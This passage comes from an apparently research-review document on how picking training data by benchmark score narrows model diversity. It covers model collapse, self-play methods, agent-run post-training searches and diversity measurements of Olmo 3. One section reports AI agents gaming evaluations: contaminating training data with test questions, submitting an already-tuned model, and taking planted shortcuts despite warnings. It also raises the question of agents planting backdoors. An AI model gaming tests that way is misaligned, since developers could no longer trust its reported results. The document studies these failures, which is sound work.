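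Variety often also raised ordinary benchmark scores, and benchmark-guided selection should keep it in those cases. The clearest losses were 3 points on MATH from SPARQ's diverse generation and 4.4 points at pass@1 between the two uses of EliteReplay's archive. Selecting by score would have rightly rejected SPARQ's more varied data, which brought no advantage on AIME either, but it would have discarded something useful in EliteReplay's case.

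Diverse data may more often fail to raise a benchmark score than lower it. In SPARQ's fixed pool, the diverse set had no advantage on MATH, and the set chosen for quality scored higher. A developer selecting by MATH score would therefore have passed over the diverse set, although it did better on AIME with many samples. The set chosen for both quality and diversity did well on both tests, and the same developer would have picked it had it been an option.

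## Experiments in which models train repeatedly on their own data

Developers often use one model's output to train the next model, which then writes training data for its successor. Several teams have run this loop for five to twenty rounds and measured what changes. Most of these experiments don't select data by benchmark score, so they test the first step of the argument only indirectly. The tests cover text prediction, math and general reasoning, but not safe behavior.

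### Model collapse and two remedies

Model collapse is the gradual degradation of models trained repeatedly on model-written data. It became widely known through a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of passages from that text, and trained the next version on the continuations. This is called the replacement design, because each round's output replaces the previous training data. The models got worse at predicting real text over successive rounds.

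Rare content disappears first because model-written text tends to leave it out (*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, 2025). Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, find that the time models take to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. If each new corpus is a random sample of the same size, a word that appeared once in the previous corpus has a 37% chance of being absent from the next one, compared with 0.7% for a word that appeared five times.

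The replacement design is harsher than normal practice, since developers rarely throw away their human-written data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead added each round's synthetic data to all the earlier data, and the models no longer collapsed. If each round adds as much text as the original set contained, real text still makes up a tenth of the total after nine rounds. However, the final model can still do worse than one trained only on real data (*Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, 2025).

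Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond Model Collapse* that selecting synthetic examples with a verifier can also prevent collapse. A verifier that runs a program or checks a sum adds information the generating model lacked, which keeps errors from building up. Selection can therefore protect a model, although it can also narrow the range of its outputs.

Simple measures of variety can miss what repeated training removes. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) trained five small models on their own text, without human data, and tracked 17 features of the writing over eleven generations. In GPT-2, the share of distinct words in each 100-word stretch rose by 10%, which on its own would suggest that the text was becoming more varied. Connectives such as "however" more than doubled in frequency, but question marks fell by 92% and passive constructions by 56%.

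Liu argues that constructions requiring more grammatical steps disappear faster. Across the five models, the number of steps predicted the rate of decline better than frequency did (correlations of 0.54 and 0.23). The link was not statistically significant for GPT-2 on its own, and the pooled test counts the same 17 features five times, once for each model. The sampling settings also excluded unlikely words in every round, which probably sped up the losses.

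### Dividing the data among several models

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, adapted the replacement design to test the effect of variety across models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the copies' output, then divided it equally among them for the next round. They measured perplexity on real text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

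A single model did best at first because it had all the real data. Its average performance over the rounds so far remained the best for only three rounds with one model family and two with the other. Over ten rounds, a group of four models did best in both families. The group of 16 started badly but improved over time, and with a larger base model it did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real text in each round reduced the damage, but the best group size still grew with the number of rounds.

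The study measures diversity by the number of models, so 16 nearly identical models count as 16, whereas a Vendi Score based on their behavior would be much lower. With more models, each one also trained on less of the degraded text per round, which helps by itself. Hodel and West report that the amount of data did not fully explain the result in follow-up checks, but the experiment doesn't show how different the models became.

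### Strong skills improve and weak ones decline

In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined the two remedies for collapse by keeping all the human data and having GPT-5-mini check and correct the answers. In each of five rounds, they added 500 synthetic instructions and fine-tuned the original model again on the whole collection. They did this with five models of up to 8 billion parameters.

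The statistical model used to estimate individual skills comes from educational testing. A language model tags the skills each question requires. The statistical model assumes that a test-taker with all the required skills answers correctly 90% of the time, and that one missing any of them answers correctly 10% of the time. If a model fails questions that combine percentages with scheduling but passes other percentage questions, its estimated mastery of scheduling falls more than its estimated mastery of percentages.

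Training Llama-3-8B on accumulated synthetic data strengthened some of its already strong skills on GSM8K, such as solving problems about money. Some weak skills, including algebra and scheduling, became weaker. The team reports the same broad pattern on physics, competition math and graduate-level science questions. They suggest that a model writing its own questions writes too many about what it already does well. The skill estimates are rough because they depend on a language model's tags and assumed error rates.

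Average scores did not show this change. With the two simplest ways of generating data, the average over four benchmarks ended 0.1 to 0.5 points above the starting model's in every case. A developer who looked only at that average would have kept the synthetic data. But models fine-tuned on the human data alone scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher, so a developer who compared against them would have rejected the synthetic data.

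Luo and colleagues' remedy, KITE, prompts the model to write questions on its weak skills and makes lower-ranked words more likely during generation. It samples ten answers to each candidate question and keeps the questions whose answers disagree moderately. KITE had the highest average score for all five models, 0.7 to 1.0 points above human data alone. With Llama-3-8B, removing the focus on weak skills lowered the average from 45.2 to 43.2. The team didn't measure the skills again after using KITE, so it is unclear whether the weak ones recovered.

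### Self-play

In self-play, a language model also creates its own problems. One copy, the challenger, writes problems for another copy, the solver, and both learn from the results. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes and solves coding tasks. R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025) applies self-play to math without an outside check on the answers.

R-Zero's solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If s is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger's reward is

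`reward = min(s, 1 − s) − repetition penalty`

A question with ten answers earns 0.5 before the penalty if five of them agree, but only 0.1 if nine do. Some versions double these amounts. The penalty applies when a question's wording resembles that of others in the same batch. The solver then trains on questions of medium difficulty and earns a reward for matching the majority answer.

The challenger receives the same prompt every time, so the variety of its questions is a form of behavioral diversity. Self-play therefore shows directly how training to raise a single score changes a model's behavior. This score depends on agreement among the solver's answers, so the result may not carry over to benchmark scores.

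In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tracked the diversity of word pairs in R-Zero's questions. Diversity fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It rose again later, but the questions had become much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs. The questions also became harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length.

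Their own method, R-Few, adds a small amount of human data: 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of a set of 232,000 questions collected from the web. Each time the challenger writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five of the human questions as examples. The solver also trains on human questions of medium difficulty. Diversity and question length stayed steady during training.

A changing set of examples probably points the challenger towards different topics, so it is less likely to settle on one successful pattern. The human questions also give the solver some material that the challenger can't narrow, much like the real data in Ferbach and colleagues' theory. Yu and colleagues never removed one and kept the other, so their experiments don't show which mattered more. Human questions from one subject tended to improve the solver most in that subject, so a narrow set of examples could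 also narrow the training.

### Questions that only look different

A steady count of word pairs doesn't guarantee that the questions require different reasoning. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, call this problem the "diversity illusion". One of their examples is the puzzle about a farm with chickens and rabbits that have 35 heads and 94 legs in total. A parking lot with 35 motorcycles and cars and 94 wheels gives exactly the same equations:

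`x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94`

A penalty based on wording treats these as different questions. R-Zero's penalty also compares questions only within a batch, so the challenger can return to an old pattern in a later round without being penalized.

Li and colleagues found that the repetition penalty fell during R-Zero's training while actual repetition rose. They had GPT-4o compare new questions with their three closest matches from earlier rounds, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Both figures are probably too high, because they told GPT-4o to treat questions as duplicates if they used the same technique and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt, so the increase is more informative than the figures themselves.

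Their remedy turns each question into a short Python program with the story removed, so that the two puzzles above become almost identical. It then penalizes a new question if its program resembles earlier ones, considering both the closest match and the average similarity. It also draws 30% of the solver's training data from old questions. With this method, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%.

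R-Diverse's solver kept improving for five rounds, whereas R-Zero's peaked and then declined. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average math score after five rounds was 52.6 with R-Diverse and 42.9 with R-Zero. R-Diverse's score fell by 3.0 points without the memory of earlier questions, and by 2.1 when questions were again compared by wording. Both forms of variety therefore seem to matter. Not all of the gain comes from variety, though, since removing only the old questions from the solver's training lowered the score by 1.4 points.

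### Blocking words at random

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) blocked a random 15% or 25% of the challenger's vocabulary for each batch of questions, except for tokens needed for formatting. When 25% is blocked, the chance that all the tokens in a template that depends on ten particular ones remain available is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The challenger therefore can't rely on one template from batch to batch.

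Without blocking, almost all of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. It showed up in the Vendi Score and in a measure of how much a model could learn from the questions, but overlap in wording stayed flat. Yu and colleagues, however, detected an early fall in word pairs. Dineen and colleagues compared question sets taken after each round of challenger training, which may be too late to detect that fall.

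With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, the Vendi Score was higher by about 15 effective question types. More of the questions were also useful. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share in the target difficulty range rose from 6.4% to 17.6%.

The table shows the solvers' average accuracy in the three studies, all of which used Qwen3 base models. The studies used different tests and training settings, so scores can be compared only within a row.

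| Remedy | Model size | Untrained | R-Zero | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Few, 5% human data | 4B | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| R-Few, 5% human data | 8B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 4B | 42.6 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 8B | 49.2 | 53.1 | 56.5 |
| Dropout, 15% blocked | 4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| Dropout, 25% blocked | 4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Dropout, 15% blocked | 8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 |
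| Dropout, 25% blocked | 8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 43.8 |

Blocking more words helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one, apparently because the smaller model was worse at finding substitutes. Dropout also hurt when an 8-billion-parameter challenger wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver.

The extra variety reduced accuracy. By the fifth round, 32% of the larger challenger's stated answers were correct with a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, compared with 38% without blocking. In one faulty example, Sophie buys 126 seeds and plants 34 on Saturday and 58 on Sunday. The challenger answered that 92 were left because it subtracted only Saturday's seeds. All ten solver attempts gave the correct answer, 34.

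To check whether the questions themselves were better, the team kept only the fifth-round questions whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each run's set. The model trained on questions from the dropout run averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on questions from the ordinary run. In a separate check, the dropout run had also produced twice as many correct questions of suitable difficulty (325 against 163), so quantity may explain part of the advantage.

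Dropout also improved the 8-billion-parameter solver on some tasks unlike its math training. Compared with ordinary self-play, it raised the solver's score by 10.1 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and by 5.0 on medical exam questions, but lowered it by 4.5 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. This is some evidence that more varied training questions make a model more robust, though the effect is uneven.

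### What a benchmark would have caught

All these self-play studies reward difficulty or agreement during training and use benchmarks only for evaluation. Rewarding benchmark gains directly could instead narrow the generated questions towards those on the test, but it could also prevent some of the damage. In Li and colleagues' experiment with the smaller model, R-Zero's math average reached 49.1 in the third round, then fell almost to the untrained level. A developer who kept each new round only if the score rose would have stopped at the third.

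That check might still come too late to preserve variety. In Dineen and colleagues' experiments, the questions had narrowed by the second round, while Li and colleagues' R-Zero scores didn't peak until the third. If both patterns occur in the same run, benchmark scores would keep rising for at least one round after the questions had narrowed.

The choice of benchmark can also affect which challenger is selected. When Dineen and colleagues blocked a quarter of the larger challenger's vocabulary, the solver's score rose from 40.8 to 51.7 on AMC, a high-school math competition, but fell from 69.9 to 68.1 on MATH-500. Scores varied considerably between runs, especially on AMC, so neither difference is certain. But a developer selecting by MATH-500 alone would have kept the challenger without blocking, which produced a narrower range of questions.

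## Records of searches that used benchmark scores to choose training data

Unlike in the self-play studies, researchers or AI agents in several recent projects used benchmark results to decide what a model should train on, and recorded what they tried. These records are the most direct evidence on the first step of the argument, selection by benchmark score. Some also show how selection affected the spread of competence across skills.

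### A search over 34 data recipes

The fullest record comes from Peng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *MM-DataLoop*. The team, at Alibaba, tried 34 data recipes on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that takes both images and text as input. They used the same five benchmarks to guide the search and to judge its success.

Each round began with scoring a model and sorting its mistakes by type, such as answers in the wrong format or details that weren't in the image. A language model then suggested changes to the data, based on earlier results and rules the team had saved from previous rounds. The changes included adding sources, having a larger model write new examples, removing examples and adjusting proportions. The team trained a fresh copy of the original model on each revised dataset and recorded its scores. The team and the language model decided together what to try next, so they didn't automatically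 keep every improvement and reject every other change.

The original model averaged 57.72 on the five benchmarks. The first four recipes made it worse. The second, which added 30,000 examples with long answers, lowered the average to 44.70, and accuracy on two of the benchmarks fell by about 25 points. The average passed its starting level at the fifth recipe and peaked at the 33rd.

| Benchmark | Questions about | Original model | Recipe 33 | Change |
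|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | Images in general, multiple choice | 55.11 | 73.54 | +18.43 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 72.64 | 78.46 | +5.82 |
| RealWorldQA | Everyday scenes | 59.8 | 63.1 | about +3.4 |
| MMMU | College subjects | 42.67 | 42.22 | −0.45 |
| MathVista | Math with images | 58.40 | 57.85 | −0.55 |
| Average | | 57.72 | 63.04 | +5.32 |

MMBench accounted for 18.43 of the 26.6 points gained in total, or about 69%. The other four benchmarks rose by about 2 points on average. The declines on MMMU and MathVista are small enough to be chance, but 33 rounds of searching improved neither score. A point gained on any benchmark raises the average equally, so selecting by the average favors whichever skill is easiest to improve.

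Peng and colleagues also broke down the results of recipe 29, which averaged 62.95, by answer format. Compared with the original model, accuracy rose by an average of 3.68 points across four groups of multiple-choice questions but fell by an average of 2.14 across five groups with free-form or numerical answers. This looks like narrowing that the overall average does not show. But the breakdown covers only one evaluation run and apparently weights small and large groups equally. It also lacks a comparison with a model trained on unselected data, so the training itself may be the cause, rather than the selection.

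Many of the successful changes removed data. Recipe 29 had 141,052 examples, while the unfiltered pool had 496,933. Models trained on the full pool averaged only about 60.1, even with three times as many training steps. The team didn't measure whether the smaller set covered fewer topics or kinds of reasoning.

Checking benchmark scores also kept some useful data from being discarded. A language model rated 82.6% of 192,000 math examples as low quality, apparently because their answers were short. Removing the lowest-rated examples lowered the average benchmark score by 0.64 points, which showed that the ratings were a poor guide.

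### How much of the winner's lead was luck

Peng and colleagues compared eight of their guided recipes with two sets of eight random ones. The guided search and both random searches started from recipe 23, which averaged 62.46. One random search could use operations that the team discovered later, while the other could use only those available before recipe 23.

| Search | Average of eight recipes | Best recipe | Standard deviation |
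|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 62.13 | 62.95 | 0.53 |
| Random, all operations | 62.35 | 62.64 | 0.29 |
| Random, earlier operations only | 62.24 | 62.73 | 0.39 |

Guided search found the best single recipe, recipe 29, but its recipes had the lowest average score. None of the differences between guided and random search was statistically significant. All three average scores were below the starting recipe's score.

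Recipe 29 differed from recipe 23 only in that the team had removed 9,967 science questions that a language model had flagged as unreliable. As a control, the team made three recipes by removing the same number of examples at random. These scored 62.93, 62.87 and 62.42, with a standard deviation of 0.276. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so luck alone should give the best of eight equally good recipes a lead of

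`1.42 × 0.276 ≈ 0.39 points`

If none of the eight guided changes had affected recipe 23's score, the best of them would still have scored about 62.85 on average. Recipe 29 scored 62.95, leaving only 0.1 points to attribute to the guidance. It also beat the average of the three random deletions by only 0.21 points, less than one standard deviation.

The noise estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only three recipes. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.14 to 1.7, so the expected lead could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5 points.

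Luck can't plausibly explain the search's whole gain of 5.32 points. With a standard deviation of 0.276, the best of 34 equally good recipes would score only about 0.6 points above their average. The later progress is doubtful, because the 17 recipes after recipe 17 added only 1.00 point to its average of 62.04, and about half of that could be luck by the same calculation. Recipes 29, 32 and 33 finished within 0.09 points of each other, so a developer who had measured diversity could have chosen the most varied of the three and lost at most 0.09 points.

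### Training for a single benchmark

AI agents can also run the whole search. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. The agent had to find or write training data, train the model and submit the result. Each run paired one of four base models with one of seven benchmarks.

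The table compares the models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, with the untrained models and with the official versions that their developers trained to follow instructions.

| Target benchmark | Untrained | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
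| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy (health advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Part of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The untrained models averaged 18.1 when the prompt included a few worked examples.

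On some narrow targets, agents beat the official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, in which a model must produce a correctly formed request to a piece of software. Google's official version, which was trained for many uses rather than one, scored 67%. An agent also raised SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. Rank and colleagues say that a model trained for a single use is less general, but they didn't test the agent's Gemma model on the other six benchmarks, so how much specializing hurt its other abilities is unknown.

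These results date from March 2026 and probably understate what agents can do now, since the best average had risen from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, which tracks the public leaderboard, describes the combined score as reflecting broad competence in this kind of training. This competence is the agent's, since the score combines results from 28 separately trained models and doesn't measure how broad any one model's abilities are.

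The agents could use any training method, but all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage. If developers leave training to agents that choose similar methods, the resulting models could become more alike.

Some agents broke the rules to raise their scores. In one round of checks, an automated judge flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents, in which test questions or material derived from them had entered the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these cases, in 84 runs. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. Kimi K2.5 submitted a model that the model's developer had already trained to follow instructions. Runs that the judge caught received the untrained model's score.

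Claude Opus 4.6 also looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. The judge counted this as contamination, but it is close to ordinary practice, since Peng and colleagues also planned new data after studying mistakes on their benchmarks. The two cases differ in how closely the new examples follow particular test questions.

A rising score is weak evidence of progress when a shortcut is available. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents that were asked to improve a public score on prediction tasks with tables of numbers. Each task contained a planted shortcut that raised this score but failed on hidden data. Agents took the shortcut in 60% of runs, and in 54% when the instructions warned against it. Bertran and colleagues saw little overfitting under ordinary instructions, but their tasks had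 no planted shortcuts.

### Searching for the best average

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, used six of the same benchmarks but required a single model to do well on all of them. A language model first lists options for data sources, ways to rewrite or correct examples, mixing proportions and training settings. A recipe combines one option from each category.

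Before each trial, the language model proposes several recipes. A statistical model fitted to earlier trials predicts how each would score in math, in coding and tool use, and in science and health. The search then trains a model on the recipe most likely to improve the available trade-offs between these three domains. A recipe that helps with science can therefore be tried even if it would do worse in math. But at the end, the search keeps the model with the highest average score.

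The table gives the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent. The free agent worked as in PostTrainBench. AutoTrainess, a rival method, gives the agent a fixed workflow.

| Method | AIME | GSM8K | BFCL | HumanEval | GPQA | HealthBench-Easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free agent | 0.0 | 58.8 | 92.0 | 35.4 | 27.9 | 8.6 | 37.1 |
| AutoTrainess | 0.0 | 73.8 | 92.0 | 58.5 | 30.8 | 15.6 | 45.1 |
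| Structured search | 6.7 | 76.7 | 91.0 | 58.5 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 45.3 |
| Official version | 26.7 | 88.5 | 94.0 | 68.9 | 35.5 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

Structured search had the highest average of the three automated methods, by 0.2 points, but scored only about half as high as AutoTrainess on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Its GPQA score was below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A developer who selected by the average would have kept the model trained with structured search.

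That lead is also too small to mean much. The search scored each recipe on half of every benchmark, except HealthBench-Easy, where it used 50 questions. Half of AIME is 15 questions, so one more correct answer raised the overall average by 1.1 points. The final scores came from the complete benchmarks, which included the questions used to choose the winner.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, structured search did better in all three domains than the free agent, the stronger of the two alternatives at that size, and raised the average from 40.8 to 53.8. Selecting by an average therefore doesn't always weaken a skill. The language model's proposals mattered less than the menu and workflow. Replacing the proposals with random recipes from the same menu lowered the average by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger one. Letting the agent work without the menu or workflow lowered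 it by 10.8 and 13.5 points, respectively.

### Effects on benchmarks outside the target

Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, measured what happens to skills outside the target. They worked with pretraining text from the web and chose documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Their method, called BETR, works as follows:

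1. Convert ten million documents and the benchmarks' training questions into embeddings.
2. For each question, rank the documents by similarity.
3. Give each document a score based on its best rank for any question.
4. Train a fast classifier to predict which documents score highly, apply it to the whole collection and keep the top 10% of the text.

BETR isn't strictly a benchmark-guided search, because it doesn't train a model on each candidate dataset and compare the scores. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that developers who keep adjusting their filters to improve benchmark results are indirectly doing much the same thing as BETR.

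They first matched the text to one benchmark at a time. The table shows the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models on three of the ten target benchmarks. WinoGrande tests understanding of pronouns, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Text chosen to match | WinoGrande | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 72.2 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 54.6 |
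| MMLU | 69.7 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 65.7 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten benchmarks | 71.0 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Selecting data to match WinoGrande alone raised the score on that test by 1.2 points compared with matching all ten benchmarks, but left the model's MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing. Unfiltered text gave an average score of 56.0, which was higher than the averages for five of the ten single-benchmark selections.

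The researchers then trained models on ten times as much text and tested them on 39 more benchmarks. The standard filter is an existing classifier trained on examples of well-written answers.

| How the text was chosen | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Standard filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Targeting the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points compared with the standard filter, but lowered scores on the others by 2.1 points. The ten cover general knowledge, common sense and language, so even a fairly mixed set of benchmarks can be too narrow to select by. The ranking reversed in the same way with a second collection of text, about 30% of which a language model had rephrased.

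Targeting the 39 benchmarks gave the opposite result. That model did at least as well as the one trained on text from the standard filter on the ten benchmarks, which the team had not used to choose its text. Performance on the ten barely changed as the number of targets rose from one to five, then improved steadily up to 39. A search guided by many different benchmarks may therefore avoid much of the narrowing. Peng and colleagues used five benchmarks, but nobody has checked whether the same numbers apply to fine-tuning.

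BETR got a higher average score when it rated each document by its best match to any one question (62.2) than by its similarity to all the questions together (58.2). The combined rating favors documents that are moderately similar to every question. Rating by best match keeps a document that is useful for a single unusual question, much as a quality-diversity archive keeps the best solution in a rare category.

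Larger models did best with lighter filtering. If C is the number of computing operations used in training, the best share of text to keep was roughly

`share kept (%) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25`

This gives 4% for 10²⁰ operations and 22% for 10²³. The team found this trend by optimizing accuracy on the ten target benchmarks, so the training data that scored best on them became broader as the models grew. The shift was much slower when a model of fixed size trained for longer.

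The overlap between two datasets was a poor guide to how similarly the models performed. The selections made by the standard filter and by similarity to the 39 benchmarks had only 32% agreement, yet they produced models with nearly the same average scores. BETR's two selections had 47% agreement and produced models with different strengths. A large change in the training data therefore doesn't establish that the model's range of skills has changed.

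### Rating the data instead of the trained model

Training a model on every candidate recipe takes a lot of computation, so some searches use a substitute for the benchmark score. Auto Evol-Instruct, for example, uses its failure rate. *DataChef* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write data recipes as computer programs. A second language model provided the reward by rating a random sample of the resulting training examples.

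An example gets a rating of 1 if it is correct, properly formatted and relevant to the target benchmark. It gets 0.4 if it is valid but irrelevant, and 0 if it is incomplete, badly formatted or wrong. The recipe's reward is the average rating, with a penalty if the program fails or produces unusable data.

This reward favors narrow data and, like other filters that rate each example on its own, does not account for redundancy. A thousand correct, relevant algebra problems that all use the same method would get the maximum reward of 1. Replacing 30% of them with correct problems from unrelated subjects would lower the reward to 0.82, and replacing them with relevant problems that use other methods would not raise it.

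The ratings predicted benchmark scores fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.59 across six target benchmarks. This was higher than for four other measures, including the Vendi Score. Someone searching for the best score on one known target would therefore have some reason to prefer these ratings to a diversity measure. This is consistent with Jung and colleagues' finding that diversity matters less on familiar tests. The comparison doesn't cover performance outside the target.

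DataChef's most striking result depends on choosing among recipes. The most promising of 32 recipes raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 66.7% on AIME 2025 (20 of 30 answers correct), twice the 33.3% scored by the model's official version. A randomly chosen working recipe gave 30.0% (9 of 30).

The reward also led to a simpler kind of narrowing. When Chen and colleagues skipped the initial supervised training on good recipes, the model learned to write trivial programs with few processing steps. They suggest that it was avoiding the penalties for failure instead of improving the data.

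### Using failures to plan new data

Developers can also make training data more varied by using test results to find gaps. *Know What You Don't Know* (Yang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSyn, a system that generates practice tasks for AI agents that use tools. The agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, or act as an in-car assistant.

EvoSyn keeps a list of features that it can vary, such as the type of request or the company policy involved. After each round of training, it tests the agent on a diagnostic set that doesn't overlap with the official test. If the agent is weak at something on the list, EvoSyn generates more tasks of that kind. If the failures have a cause that isn't on the list, it adds a new feature. For example, the in-car assistant did poorly after the first round on tasks that required many changes to settings, so EvoSyn added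 the number of settings changes as a feature. After the second round, it added the number of times the agent has to look something up.

To measure diversity, Yang and colleagues reduced each solution to a pattern of actions, such as looking something up, making a change and looking again. They computed the entropy of these patterns and scaled it to between 0 and 1. The table gives this measure and the trained agent's success rate on the official tests.

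| Version of EvoSyn | Airline success (%) | Airline data diversity | In-car success (%) | In-car data diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.3 | 0.769 | 72.6 | 0.938 |
| Without feedback from tests | 66.0 | 0.538 | 61.3 | 0.750 |
| One agent does every step | 54.7 | 0.077 | 40.6 | 0.467 |

In EvoSyn, feedback from tests raised both success and diversity, so using test results to guide data generation doesn't have to narrow the data. This is probably because EvoSyn uses the results to decide what to add. It keeps all the verified tasks from earlier rounds, whereas a search that compares whole recipes discards those that score lower.

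The diagnostic set and the official test come from the same environments, so these results don't show how the agent would perform in unfamiliar ones.

### What the researchers tested

The table lists what each study measured besides performance on its targets.

| Study | Guide for choosing data | Diversity | Tests not used for selection | Safety of trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Average of five benchmarks | No | No | No |
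| Rank and colleagues | One target benchmark | No | No other benchmarks | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Part of each of six benchmarks | No | Only the unused questions from the same six | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Ratings by a language model | Only as a predictor of scores | The target benchmark only | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Failures on a diagnostic set | Yes, in the training data | Official tests in the same environments | No |
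| Mizrahi and colleagues | Similarity to benchmark questions | Number of target benchmarks | Yes, benchmarks outside the target | No |

None of these teams measured how much a trained model's answers to the same prompt varied, or how many ways it could solve a problem. Rank and colleagues recorded rule-breaking by the agents that did the training, not by the models those agents produced. They list the safety of such agents as future work, including whether an agent would insert a backdoor into a model it trains.

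## Measurements of diversity in released models

Several teams have given released models the same prompts many times and measured how much the answers vary. This measures behavioral diversity directly, which the recorded searches do not. Developers rarely publish how they chose their training data, so these measurements can show that a model's answers narrowed, but not that selecting data by benchmark score caused it.

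### Three lineages of Olmo 3

The most detailed measurements come from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 copies, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from the same base model. The copies include the base model and three lineages:

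- Think reasons at length before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked answers from just two teacher models.
- Instruct answers directly. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero is a set of six models that skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization and went straight to reinforcement learning.

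The team gave every model prompts from 15 tasks, including math, code, summaries, stories and questions about contested values, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. They deleted Think's reasoning before measuring, so the results cover only final answers. Their main measure was the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

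| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

The Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of distinct answers among 16, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. On grade-school math, the finished Think model scored 1.3, so its 16 answers were only slightly more varied than a single answer.

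The wording of the answers stayed as varied or became more varied, while their meanings converged. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who tracked only wording would have concluded that the stories were becoming more varied. The starting score for wording may have been low partly because the base model repeated itself within each story.

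The RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A model that training barely changes will keep most of its variety, so RL-Zero's 93% for variety does not show that reinforcement learning can match the gains of Instruct or Think while preserving variety.

### Why the number of teachers may not be the cause

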